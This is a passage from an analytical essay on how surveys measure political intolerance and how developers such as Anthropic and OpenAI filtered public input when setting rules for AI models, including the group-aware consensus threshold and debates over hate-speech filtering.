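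The purpose of a court reform often best explains how people react to it. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let the US Supreme Court, which had struck down parts of his economic programme, grow from nine justices to as many as fifteen. Congress refused. In 2011 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary enlarged the Constitutional Court from eleven judges to fifteen. People who judge the two plans differently usually point to what each leader wanted a friendlier court to allow, and their view of that depends on their politics.

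Purposes are also hard to prove. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, was on trial for corruption when Levin announced his plan. Zimuky reports an account that Levin turned down the justice ministry in 2020 because he lacked permission to carry out his ideas, and that he got that permission only after the trial had begun. This makes it plausible that Netanyahu acted out of self-interest, but Levin had advocated changing the courts for much of his career. A voter who supported the plan could have shared Levin's reasons, Netanyahu's, both or neither.

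### How citizens judge such acts

Charles Black, an American constitutional lawyer whom Waldron quotes, called opposition to judicial review "a sometime thing", meaning that people support judicial review in the cases they cherish and oppose it when they dislike the outcome. American liberals became more critical of judicial review when a conservative Supreme Court began striking down their laws. Experiments on support for democratic norms have since found similar inconsistencies.

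In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Graham and Svolik had roughly 1,700 Americans choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature. They randomly varied the candidates' party, policies and personal characteristics, and gave some candidates a position that the researchers considered undemocratic. One was that a governor should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party. Others included closing polling stations in the other party's areas and prosecuting journalists.

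Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost 11.7% of the vote on average. The loss fell to 3.5% when the candidates differed in party and policy as they usually do in real elections. Only about 13% of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over such a position if it meant voting for the other party. Members of both parties also judged the other party's violations more harshly than their own party's.

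These results show that a voter's choice of candidate is poor evidence of their views on courts. A Republican who votes for a candidate who would ignore judges may dislike that position but care more about taxes. A filter that inferred illiberal preferences from votes would misclassify many such people. The experiment is less informative about legislative overrides, because its court example was outright defiance of judges.

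In *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022) tested whether Americans apply the same standard to both parties. Their experiment was a kind of swap test that randomly varied which party would benefit from measures that weaken democratic norms. Both Democrats and Republicans were more willing to support the measures when their own party held power. The researchers call this "democratic hypocrisy" and connect it with strong partisanship and the belief that the other party is a threat.

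Respondents may not feel hypocritical, because their policy preferences may affect what they regard as democratic. Krishnarajan's *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023) tested this with survey experiments in the United States and 22 democracies, varying whether a politician broke democratic rules and whether the respondent wanted the politician's policy. People tended to see undemocratic behaviour as more democratic when it served a policy they liked, and lawful, democratic behaviour as undemocratic when it served a policy they disliked.

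Krishnarajan's finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify undemocratic preferences by asking the public. Suppose that 520 of 1,000 citizens support the governing party, 480 support the opposition, and everyone approves of overriding the courts only when their own party governs. A majority of 520 would call the override acceptable. If 40 of them then switched to the opposition and it won the next election, a majority of 520 would again call the override acceptable, but 960 of the 1,000 citizens would have changed their minds.

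## How surveys measure intolerance and why the targets matter

Krishnarajan found that when people are asked what is democratic, their answers partly reflect which policies they like. To count intolerant people, political scientists have long used a less direct method, describing an unpopular person or group and asking what respondents would let them do. Someone still has to choose the groups, and whether the left or the right looks more tolerant can depend on that choice.

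### Stouffer's questions about communists and atheists

The standard questions come from the sociologist Samuel Stouffer's 1955 book *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties*. Blum and Kalven (1956), in *The Art of Opinion Research*, describe the survey behind it. Between May and July 1954, two agencies interviewed about 5,000 members of the American public and 1,500 community leaders. During those months, Senator Joseph McCarthy, who had made his name hunting communists, clashed with the US Army in hearings.

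Stouffer asked about communists, socialists and people who opposed all churches and religion. *A Review of the Stouffer Civil Liberties Items* (Smith, 2009) reports that, for each group, he asked whether such a person should be free to make a speech, teach in a college and have a book in the public library. Respondents who would allow more across these nine questions look more tolerant.

More than 80% of the public would not let an atheist teach in a college. People were more tolerant of socialists than of atheists, and slightly more tolerant of atheists than of admitted communists. Community leaders were more tolerant than the general public, and tolerance rose with education and fell with age.

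These questions measure toleration only when respondents object to the group they are asked about. A socialist who would let socialists speak scores the same point as a conservative who would, though only the conservative is putting up with an opponent. The survey doesn't ask the socialist about a group he dislikes, such as the Ku Klux Klan, so it doesn't test his tolerance. When most of the targets are on the left, people on the left look tolerant partly because they object to fewer of them.

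Stouffer's choice made sense because he was studying reactions to communism. The bias mattered more once researchers used his questions to measure tolerance in general. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, adopted them in 1972 and later added other targets: a gay man in 1973, a believer in black genetic inferiority and an advocate of military rule in 1976, and a Muslim clergyman who preaches hatred of the United States in 2008.

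Respondents were much less tolerant of the last addition, the clergyman. Smith reports that in 2008, 76.0% would let an opponent of religion give a speech and 65.9% would let a communist, but only 40.9% would let the clergyman. The survey also describes the clergyman more harshly, as preaching hatred of the respondents' own country, while the communist only admits to being a communist.

### Letting people choose the group they like least

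Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus (1979), in *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance*, proposed a different method. They argued that a survey should first find out which groups or ideas each respondent objects to. Their *least-liked-group* method works like this:

1. The interviewer shows the respondent a list of political groups from the left and the right.
2. The respondent picks the group they like least, or names one that isn't on the list.
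3. The interviewer asks whether that group should have certain rights, such as holding public rallies or teaching in public schools.
4. The respondent's score depends on how many of these rights they would allow.

Milton Himmelfarb (1979) sent colleagues at the American Jewish Committee extracts from the article, including the original list: socialists, fascists, communists, the Ku Klux Klan, the anti-communist John Birch Society, the Black Panthers, the Symbionese Liberation Army (a violent revolutionary group), atheists, and people for and against abortion.

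The two methods can rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose Ruth is a socialist and Frank a conservative. Ruth would let communists, socialists and atheists do anything Stouffer asked about. She likes the Klan least, and would keep a Klansman's book in the library but not let him speak or teach. Frank likes communists least. He would let communists, socialists and atheists speak and would keep their books in the library, but he wouldn't let any of them teach.

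| | Ruth | Frank | Who looks more tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stouffer's three groups | Allows 9 of 9 | Allows 6 of 9 | Ruth |
| The group each likes least | Allows 1 of 3 | Allows 2 of 3 | Frank |

Stouffer-style surveys had shown tolerance rising sharply since the 1950s, but Sullivan and colleagues found little change. They agreed that Americans had become more tolerant of communists, socialists and atheists, but concluded that people had turned their intolerance towards other groups. Half of self-described conservatives chose two left-wing groups as the ones they most disliked, compared with about one in ten liberals. Education also made much less difference to tolerance than in Stouffer's results, because less educated people were especially hostile to the left-wing groups he had asked about.

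The claim that tolerance had barely changed is less secure than the criticism of Stouffer's list. Nobody had asked the least-liked question in 1954, so the comparison assumes that communists, socialists and atheists were the groups most people would have chosen then. Later evidence suggests a modest improvement. Good Authority's *Is Joe McCarthy Still with Us* reports that the political scientist James Gibson found 54% of Americans in 2005 would not let a communist give a speech, down from 68% in Stouffer's survey. The result was about the same when Gibson asked people about their own least-liked group. But in the General Social Survey three years later, at most 34% would have stopped a communist from speaking, so surveys can produce very different results even when they ask about the same group.

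Himmelfarb took the new findings to mean that earlier research had mostly measured the right's intolerance of the left, and that a larger left now seemed to be intolerant of the right. That is a fair reading, but Stouffer's left-wing targets only exaggerated the liberals' lead over conservatives in the 1970s and don't explain all of it. When Sullivan and his colleagues applied their own method in a 1982 book, liberals were still 10% more likely than conservatives to count as "more tolerant". In the General Social Survey of 1976, liberals were also more willing to grant liberties to a racist and to an advocate of military rule.

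Sullivan and his colleagues called this variety of targets "pluralistic intolerance" and thought it less dangerous than the intolerance of the 1950s, because people who disagree about whom to silence are less likely to combine against one group. Gibson objected in *Pluralistic Intolerance in America* (1986) that people who supported repressing left-wing groups also supported repressing right-wing ones. If so, disagreement about which group is worst offers less protection than it seems to, because someone who most wants to silence communists may also be willing to silence the Klan.

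### Changing the politics of the target

Another way to test for bias is to ask some participants about left-wing targets and others about right-wing ones. *Political Intolerance, Right and Left* (Crawford and Pilanski, 2014) used this method in response to research that had linked intolerance more strongly to conservatism than to liberalism. Some of the targets were direct opposites, such as activists for and against gay rights.

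Across seven judgments, more conservative participants were more intolerant of left-wing targets, and more liberal participants were more intolerant of right-wing targets. In the statistical analysis, perceived threat from the target fully accounted for both relationships. This fits the idea that people restrict groups because they fear them. But people who already want to restrict a group may describe it as threatening to justify themselves.

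*The Ideological Conflict Hypothesis* (2014) combines work from three independent laboratories and concludes that liberals and conservatives are about equally intolerant of groups they find threatening and ideologically different from themselves. Crawford (2015) says that earlier studies had relied mostly or entirely on left-wing targets. In the newer studies, conservatives' dislike of groups such as atheists and poor people roughly matched liberals' dislike of groups such as evangelical Christians and wealthy people.

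These studies are good evidence against the claim that only one side is intolerant. They are weaker evidence that the two sides are equally intolerant, because that comparison requires targets that provoke each side equally. Atheists, for example, may not provoke conservatives as much as evangelical Christians provoke liberals.

### Offensive speech about race, gender and religion

In *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States*, Chong, Citrin and Levy (2022) found that the side that used to be more tolerant of some kinds of speech is now the less tolerant one. They scored answers to the Stouffer-style questions from 0, for people who would grant a target no liberties, to 1, for people who would grant it all of them.

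| Target | Liberals, 1976 | Conservatives, 1976 | Liberals, 2018 | Conservatives, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Advocate of military rule | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Communist or atheist (average) | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Liberals became more tolerant of every target except the racist, the only one on which they lost their lead over conservatives. People under 40 changed in a similar way. In 1976 they were much more tolerant of the racist than older people (0.67 against 0.46), but by 2018 they were slightly less tolerant (0.51 against 0.56). College graduates' tolerance score for the racist fell from 0.84 to 0.61, while other people's hardly changed.

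In February 2021 the researchers also ran an experiment in a national survey. They randomly gave each participant questions about one of three kinds of speech. For example, some participants judged a humour magazine that ridiculed black people, women or other minorities. A second group judged one that ridiculed people who warn about climate change, and a third judged one that ridiculed military veterans. The scores again run from 0 to 1.

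| Speech | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive to minorities | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Other right-wing speech | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Left-wing speech | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Liberals treated left-wing speech and ordinary right-wing speech alike, but were much less tolerant of speech that offended minorities. Conservatives' tolerance depended mainly on whether the speech was left-wing or right-wing. Chong and colleagues conclude that liberals haven't given up on free speech in general but increasingly make an exception for speech that conflicts with equality. The comparison is imperfect because the three sets of questions also differed in severity. One left-wing item was an advertisement for helping enemy nations harm the United States, which many people would consider worse than mocking climate campaigners.

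Two surveys of registered voters in California, in 2016 and 2020, also tested milder statements, asking whether a public university should let an invited speaker go ahead despite protests. Only 33% of liberals would allow a speaker who said that colleges admit too many unqualified minority students because of their race, compared with 75% of conservatives. Liberals were also less tolerant of a speaker who said that stay-at-home mothers contribute nothing to society (49% compared with 80%), although the researchers classed that statement as left-wing. Liberals were less tolerant than conservatives of nine of the ten speakers and equally tolerant of the other.

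The exception was a speaker who called the Catholic Church a breeding ground for sexual predators, whom 67% of each group would allow. When the speaker called mosques breeding grounds for jihadi terrorism, 64% of conservatives but only 31% of liberals would allow it. The pair resembles a swap test, which checks whether people judge an example the same way when its political sides are switched. On this pair, liberals were less even-handed than conservatives. A liberal could reply that the two statements aren't equivalent, because Muslims are a small minority in the United States and may have more to fear from such accusations. A survey can't settle that disagreement about which groups need protection.

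Chong and colleagues think people learned these attitudes from universities, the media and other institutions that increasingly weighed free speech against equality. Consistent with this, tolerance of the racist fell most among the groups most exposed to such arguments. But the researchers didn't directly observe the arguments changing anyone's mind.

### Before and after the killing of George Floyd

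The least-liked method gives a somewhat different picture. *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era* (Mutz, 2024) used it in four waves of a national survey between February 2020 and October 2022, with between 2,601 and 4,124 respondents in each. Respondents chose their least-liked group from a list of nine left-leaning and nine right-leaning groups, then answered six questions about its freedom of expression, including whether the government should make social media companies censor its posts.

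Offering equal numbers of groups did not produce equal numbers of choices. These are the results from October 2022:

| Respondents | Chose a left-leaning group | Chose a right-leaning group | Chose a racist group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 8% | 92% | 65% |
| Independents | 26% | 74% | 51% |
| Republicans | 59% | 41% | 30% |

The last column counts people who chose racists, white supremacists or the Klan, all of which are also right-leaning. Racist groups were the most common choice even among Republicans.

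Democrats were less willing than Republicans to grant rights to the disliked group they had chosen. The large number of Democrats who chose racists doesn't fully explain this, because among people who chose other groups, Democrats were still less tolerant than independents, and Republicans fell in between. More educated people were more tolerant whichever kind of group they disliked.

In the first wave, three months before the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, at least half of the respondents already chose a racist group, and Democrats were less tolerant than Republicans. Mutz suspects that the killing and the protests that followed help explain why so many people chose racists. Those events may have strengthened these attitudes, but they can't have created them.

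Mutz agrees with Chong and colleagues that Democrats or liberals have become the less tolerant side on some measures, but they disagree about how widely this applies. Chong and colleagues see it as an exception that liberals make for speech about race and other identities. Mutz suggests that the exception may have spread to other groups, because people who have made one exception find the next one easier. Her results can't show that one exception caused another, since Democrats could have disliked both kinds of group all along. The findings may also differ because the studies asked about different targets. Liberals who would tolerate jokes about climate campaigners may be less tolerant of the group they like least in the country.

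### Objections to the scales

The least-liked method ensures that everyone judges a group they dislike, but some of these groups are more threatening than others. The Symbionese Liberation Army had recently committed violence when it appeared on the 1979 list. Someone who would ban its rallies may fear violence, which isn't a reason to ban an atheist's speech. Mutz therefore recommends leaving violent groups off the list. Even among peaceful groups, one person may detest their choice while another only mildly dislikes it. According to Sniderman's *Political Realism* (2023), the method's Achilles' heel is that researchers can't explain why some people feel more threatened by their opponents than others do.

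The method also gives little information about how many groups a person would silence. Someone who would ban only the Klan and someone who would ban all eighteen groups on Mutz's list can get the same score. Stouffer's questions do cover several groups, but only ones that researchers chose.

A third approach asks about policies instead of groups. Gibson compared all three in *Measuring Political Tolerance and General Support for Pro–Civil Liberties Policies* (2013) and found that they seem to measure somewhat different things. He argues that citizens may legitimately disagree about how far civil liberties should extend in general, whereas political intolerance singles out particular groups. On that view, a voter who wants strict limits on demonstrations has a debatable policy preference if the limits apply to everyone, but is intolerant if they apply only to communists.

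Policy questions can have a political slant too. Sniderman praises an index of support for civil liberties from the early 1980s. Among the general public, 66% of liberals and 23% of conservatives scored high on it. One of its subjects was whether the government should step in to ensure that minorities get equal treatment in jobs and housing. A conservative who objects to government regulation of employers could lose points on that question without wanting to silence anyone.

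Which party appears more intolerant also depends on the acts a survey asks about. *Partisans Overestimate Their Side's Intolerance* asked Americans about restricting the opposing party's speech. On a scale from 1 to 7, Democrats averaged 3.68 and Republicans 3.22 in one sample of 846 people, and 4.62 and 3.93 in another of 1,103. But when it asked the same people about undemocratic tactics and political violence, Republicans scored slightly higher in both samples (2.18 against 1.89, and 2.13 against 2.04).

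Refusing someone a right does not always show intolerance in the philosophers' sense, which depends on the reason for the refusal. Surveys record whether people would deny a freedom, but usually not why. Someone might bar a communist from teaching because he thinks colleges should choose teachers for their skill and doubts that a communist would teach fairly. Nobody has a general right to a college post, so it is debatable whether he is denying a freedom at all.

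An experiment in Norway that Sniderman describes shows how much reasons can matter. Researchers asked a national sample whether Muslims should be free to hold a public rally, and randomly varied its purpose. Only a minority opposed each of the rallies to explain Islamic values, to preach Islamic values and to explain conservative ideas about women. But two in three opposed a rally to *preach* conservative ideas about women. People who scored as intolerant on a separate measure opposed every version, so most of the increase in opposition came from tolerant people.

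Sniderman thinks these people put women's equality ahead of Muslims' freedom. He considers the result illiberal but doesn't think intolerance caused it. To check whether people were objecting to Islam itself, researchers asked whether they would rent a library room to a group that wanted to preach that homosexuality is a sin. Only 14% would rent it to Muslims and 19% to Christians. Sniderman thinks the gap is too small to matter, although it is statistically significant. He also warns that the rally result comes from one experiment in one country.

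### What a filter would take from the scale

Suppose a developer uses one of these scales to decide whose preferences to leave out. Stouffer's questions would exclude Frank first, while the least-liked method would exclude Ruth first. Because a tolerance score describes a person, either scale would filter out people rather than particular preferences.

Choosing equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing targets would not solve the problem, because the result still depends on which right-wing targets the scale includes. In the 2021 experiment by Chong and colleagues, conservatives look less tolerant if the scale gives equal weight to left-wing speech and ordinary right-wing speech: they average 0.62 and liberals 0.65. If speech that offends minorities replaces the ordinary right-wing speech, liberals look less tolerant, averaging about 0.55 while conservatives average about 0.60.

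Solomon and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by randomly varying the target and the severity of posts separately, but they still had to choose four target groups. Any filter calibrated on a tolerance scale also depends on which targets were chosen. A developer who includes racist speech treats wanting to restrict it as a possible sign of intolerance, while one who leaves it out treats that wish as acceptable. Supporters and opponents of hate-speech laws disagree about which treatment is right.

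## Screening the public's statements before training an AI

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Moderators removed hateful proposals, among others, and the two organisations then kept only those that people with different opinions widely supported. This filtering was not based on a tolerance scale. Anthropic trained a model on the remaining proposals.

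The rules formed a *constitution*, a written list of principles for a model to follow. In Anthropic's training method, a grader model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Those choices then guide the chatbot's training. A statement that doesn't become a principle has no influence at this stage.

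### From 1,127 statements to 275

The exercise ran on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the 1,002 participants as a representative sample of US adults by age, gender, income and geography. The organisers could not balance the sample by race. They also admitted only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI. This condition was meant to reduce meaningless submissions, which had been too common in pilots without it, rather than to exclude intolerant people.

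Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained, about a quarter of the total. Moderators removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand, as well as "hateful or offensive statements". Where they could, they rewrote statements instead of deleting them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

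Neither Huang and colleagues nor Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the same exercise, reports how many statements moderators removed as hateful. Polis's data exports don't show this either. According to The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the platform's documentation, an export marks a rejected statement with "-1" but has no column for the reason, so readers have to guess which statements moderators rejected as hateful.

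The organisers didn't define "hateful" in either account. Huang and colleagues cite two guides as the basis for their criteria. One, The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*, covers spam, duplicates and statements that combine several ideas, but has no category for hate. The other, the Crowd Wisdom Project's policy of July 2023, prohibits hate speech and "any form of discrimination" without defining either. One moderator could use that wording to reject "The AI should help citizens before immigrants", and another could use it to reject "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", which the organisers had put to the vote as an example.

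The term "offensive" is broader still. When Chong and colleagues asked Californians which speakers a university should allow, liberals and conservatives disagreed about most of them. Moderators with different politics would therefore probably disagree about which statements are too offensive to include.

Anthropic quotes two of the rejected statements. One was a request that the AI use the most up-to-date database, which a constitution can't bring about. The other began "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record" and also included a request for limits on illegal uses. Anthropic lists this second statement as an example of a subjective judgment but doesn't say why it was removed. A moderator looking for intolerance might have removed it because it would deny a group of people access to a technology. The reason could also have been that it combined two ideas, or that it concerned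 who may use the product rather than how the model should answer.

The Collective Intelligence Project made these decisions alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that "Reasonable people can disagree with our decisions". Participants had a feedback form, and Huang and colleagues received no reports of bad experiences. That is weak evidence that people accepted the moderation, because Polis doesn't normally tell participants whether moderators have rejected their statements. The Crowd Wisdom Project allows appeals, but people can appeal only if they notice that their statement is missing.

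### Multiplying the groups' agreement

The second filter used votes instead of moderators' judgments. Polis compares how people have voted, places those with similar votes close together on a two-dimensional map, and divides them into opinion groups. In this exercise it found two. The organisers then gave each statement a score called *group-aware consensus*, which is the product of the groups' agreement rates:

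group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A score of 1 means everybody in both groups agrees with the statement, and a score of 0 means nobody in at least one group does. In The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the agreement rate is the number of "agree" votes divided by all votes, so passing lowers the score as much as disagreeing does. The calculation also adds two imaginary votes to each group, one "agree" and one of another kind, to prevent a statement with only two or three votes from getting an extreme score.

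The organisers kept statements scoring above about 0.723. These examples assume two groups of equal size:

| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Average | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 85% | 0.7125 | Dropped |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | Dropped, by a hair |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.7396 | Kept |
| 100% | 72% | 86% | 0.7200 | Dropped |

A statement with 85% average agreement fails regardless of how the groups divide. A statement with 86% passes if the groups agree with it at similar rates, but fails if one group is unanimous and the other agrees much less. The rule is therefore much stricter than a majority vote, and slightly stricter still for statements that divide the groups.

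The cutoff of 0.723 came from the length of Anthropic's own constitution and has no moral significance. Anthropic's employees had written a constitution with 95 distinct ideas, and the organisers wanted the public one to match it because they knew that training worked with a constitution of that size. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, and the last ones scored about 0.723. A longer original would have let more of the public's statements qualify. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements were excluded.

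Group-aware consensus is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", since even a small group can block a statement if its members unite against it. But it also protects any intolerant minority that forms an opinion group. Suppose a group of 900 participants and a group of 100 vote on the statement "The AI should not help anyone humiliate a religious minority." If 97% of the large group and 60% of the small group agree, the statement has 93.3% support overall but scores only 0.58, so the small group blocks it, whether its dissenters worry about censorship or enjoy humiliating people.

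Conversely, a minority can be overruled if its members don't form a group of their own. Suppose a tenth of each opinion group is devoutly religious, and all of these people reject a statement that everyone else accepts. Since 90% of each group agrees, the statement scores 0.81 and enters the constitution despite their objections. If the devout had formed a separate group, the score would have been close to zero.

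In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) criticize Polis's method mainly for relying on a single way of dividing people, which may miss divisions that matter. They also show that it can reward lopsided support when the groups differ in size. Imagine groups of 70 and 30 people, and two statements that 60 people approve. The first has 60% support in each group and scores 0.36. The second has the support of all 30 people in the small group but only 30 of the 70 in the large one, and scores 0.43.

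Blair and colleagues would instead divide the participants once for each of the other statements, into those who approve of it and those who don't. A statement scores well if it has support on both sides of many such divisions. This approach would remove the need to choose one set of groups, and in their experiments it was also less sensitive to missing votes, which matters because most people vote on only a small share of the statements. However, the score would still depend on which statements moderators reject, because rejected statements can't be used to divide people.

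### What the two filters left

The statement "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) was excluded because too few participants agreed with it. Readers could easily mistake this for the work of the hate filter, but the moderators had kept the statement in. Huang and colleagues list it beside "AI should be an ordained minister", which failed for the same reason. The person who wrote the DEI statement lost a vote, while people whose statements the moderators rejected have a different complaint, because their proposals were not kept in the count.

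Some other statements failed because the two opinion groups disagreed about them, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The organisers had written both as part of a set of 21 "seed" statements, which gave participants examples of what to submit. At least nine of the 21 entered the constitution almost word for word, including the ones against racism, cruelty and threats. None of the six seed statements about contested political values did. These covered marginalised communities, historical injustices, free speech, the common good, individual liberty and democracy.

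Dropping both sides of a dispute is fairer than dropping one, and nobody had to call either side intolerant. But the finished constitution, printed in full in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, is still not neutral on speech. Its 75 principles include one favouring the response that "least promotes hate speech or harmful ideologies", and others discouraging bigotry and "extreme beliefs". They do not include the seed statement that the AI should protect free speech even when the content might be offensive.

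These principles probably did well partly because they are vague. Someone who counts criticism of Islam as hate speech and someone who counts only calls for violence can both agree that an AI shouldn't promote hate speech. The free-speech statement spelled out its downside, so people who objected to that could vote against it. A high threshold for agreement therefore favours vague wording, which postpones the dispute until someone has to apply the principle.

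The grader model had to apply the principle on hate speech. This can conflict with another of the 75 principles, which favours the response most likely to answer "without filter". Huang and colleagues didn't rank the principles and left the model to resolve such conflicts. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a constitution is a product of preference aggregation, and that someone still has to use discretion when its principles conflict.

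Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on the company's own constitution. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, such as disability and religion, and the two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests. On political surveys, both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, and the choice of constitution made no measurable difference to that gap. Consulting a broad sample of Americans therefore did not make the model politically balanced, though the test can't show whether this was due to moderation, the threshold or the rest of the training.

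The Collective Intelligence Project has since worked with smaller communities. In its *Community Models*, groups such as Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy write their own constitutions. This doesn't require agreement across a whole country, but a minority within each community can still be outvoted.

### OpenAI's consultation in 2025

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, instead consulted the public to find out whether people agreed with its existing Model Spec, a published set of rules for how its models should behave. As OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains, about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might disagree about the best answer, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings.

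OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. However, the model may have interpreted the rules differently from how OpenAI intended. OpenAI adds that the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect what the model had learned about people's preferences rather than support for the rules.

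Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around what OpenAI calls "speech boundaries", which included political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An average of 80% is a poor measure of agreement on these topics. If a fifth of the questions were disputes about speech, and people agreed with the rules on 20% of those and 95% of the rest, the average would still be 80%.

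OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposals for changing the rules. It adopted some of these proposals, postponed others, and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two proposals that OpenAI didn't adopt had considerable support. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI kept its restriction because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. OpenAI postponed the other, which would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, for further research and product work.

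In Goodin's terms, OpenAI applied an output filter to the results, whereas the moderators in 2023 applied an input filter to the statements. One advantage of OpenAI's approach is that nobody had to judge whether the people who wanted tailored political messages were intolerant. A participant could want them for harmless reasons, such as writing to pensioners about pensions, and OpenAI could still worry about the effects of millions of such messages. The public could also see that OpenAI had overruled it, at least where OpenAI published the proposal. But participants had no vote on whether OpenAI's reasons were good enough, and OpenAI had already chosen the prompts.

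### OpenAI's rules on contested topics

One change OpenAI did adopt was a new rule on political writing. The rule, which OwnYourAI reproduces, allows persuasive content for a broad audience "regardless of the political topic", provided it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. Under it, users should get help writing a leaflet calling for far fewer immigrants or one calling for open borders.

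OpenAI says in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that it aims for ChatGPT to have no political bias "in any direction". Its *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes objectivity as the default and presents it as a way to let people make up their own minds.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives a fuller account. It distinguishes *hard rules*, which users and outside developers cannot override, from *defaults*, which they can. Most hard rules forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm or break the law. Objectivity is a default, so a user who asks about a wealth tax should get a balanced answer unless they explicitly ask for the case against it. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in products such as ChatGPT.

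Defaults that users can change leave fewer disputes to settle collectively. If each user can choose an essay's point of view, nobody has to combine a million users' politics into one answer. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not having its models decide which instructions to obey based on what is good for society. That would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". As an example of respecting users' freedom, OpenAI says that a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

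This works less well when one user's request affects someone else. A balanced answer about a religion harms nobody, but a thousand leaflets calling its followers vermin may harm the people who have to walk past them. OpenAI can let the user decide whether to produce such leaflets or make a hard rule against them, and either decision favours one side of the dispute between Waldron and Dworkin. The company accepts that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value judgments and that greater intelligence alone won't settle them.

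### A vote with intolerant people on both sides

Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether its assistant should refuse to write attacks on a religion. Of the 52 who say yes, 40 want to protect religious minorities and 12 want everyone to obey a norm against blasphemy. Of the 48 who say no, 28 want to protect free speech and 20 want help degrading a minority.

| Whose votes the filter removes | For refusing | Against refusing | Result |
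|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 52 | 48 | The rule passes |
| The 12 who want a blasphemy norm | 40 | 48 | The rule fails |
| The 20 who want to degrade a minority | 52 | 28 | The rule passes |
| Both | 40 | 28 | The rule passes |

The tests philosophers have proposed lead to different rows. The 12 object to blasphemy and so want to deny others a freedom, which fits the definition of an intolerant preference. The 20 are malicious, but their vote by itself doesn't deny anyone the freedom to worship or speak. A filter that applied the definition literally would therefore remove only the 12, and the rule would fail. Harsanyi's filter would remove the 20 for malice but could keep the 12, who may sincerely want to save people from sin. Waldron's view makes it easier to justify removing both groups, because he thinks public attacks can take away a minority's assurance of equal standing.

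Someone who considers every restriction on speech illiberal would go further and remove all 52 supporters, including the 40 who want to protect minorities, and then report unanimous opposition. Someone who considers it illiberal to leave minorities exposed to such attacks would remove all 48 opponents and report unanimous support.

Group-aware consensus would avoid choosing among these filters but leave the question unanswered. To score 0.723, a statement needs the support of at least 72.3% of every group. Neither "The assistant should refuse" nor "The assistant should not refuse" can reach that with 52 or 48 supporters out of 100. Both would drop out, and the model would have to rely on a vaguer principle, such as the one against hate speech.

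The example also assumes that the developer knows people's motives, but some of the 20 would probably claim to be defending free speech. If the filter caught the same share of the 12 and the 20, the rule would still pass. For instance, if it caught half of each group, the vote would be 46 to 38. But objections to blasphemy may be easier to recognise, because people who believe in the norm have little reason to hide it. If the filter caught all 12 and only 8 of the 20, the vote would be tied at 40 and the rule would not pass.

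## What automated classifiers count as hateful

The moderators of Anthropic's 2023 exercise could read all 1,127 statements themselves, but a developer with millions would need software. The closest existing tool is a hate-speech *classifier*, a program that labels a text "hateful" or "not hateful", often by scoring it and comparing the score with a cut-off. Online platforms use classifiers to help decide which posts to remove.

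A preference filter has to assess the wish a text expresses, whereas a classifier rates the text itself. "Citizens with foreign parents should lose the vote" contains no insults, but the policy would take away a basic liberty. "Bigots are scum, and everyone should be free to worship" is abusive, but it expresses a wish for freedom.

Developers make a political choice at each step of building a classifier, when they write a definition, collect labelled examples, train or prompt a model, and choose a cut-off.

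### Writing the definition

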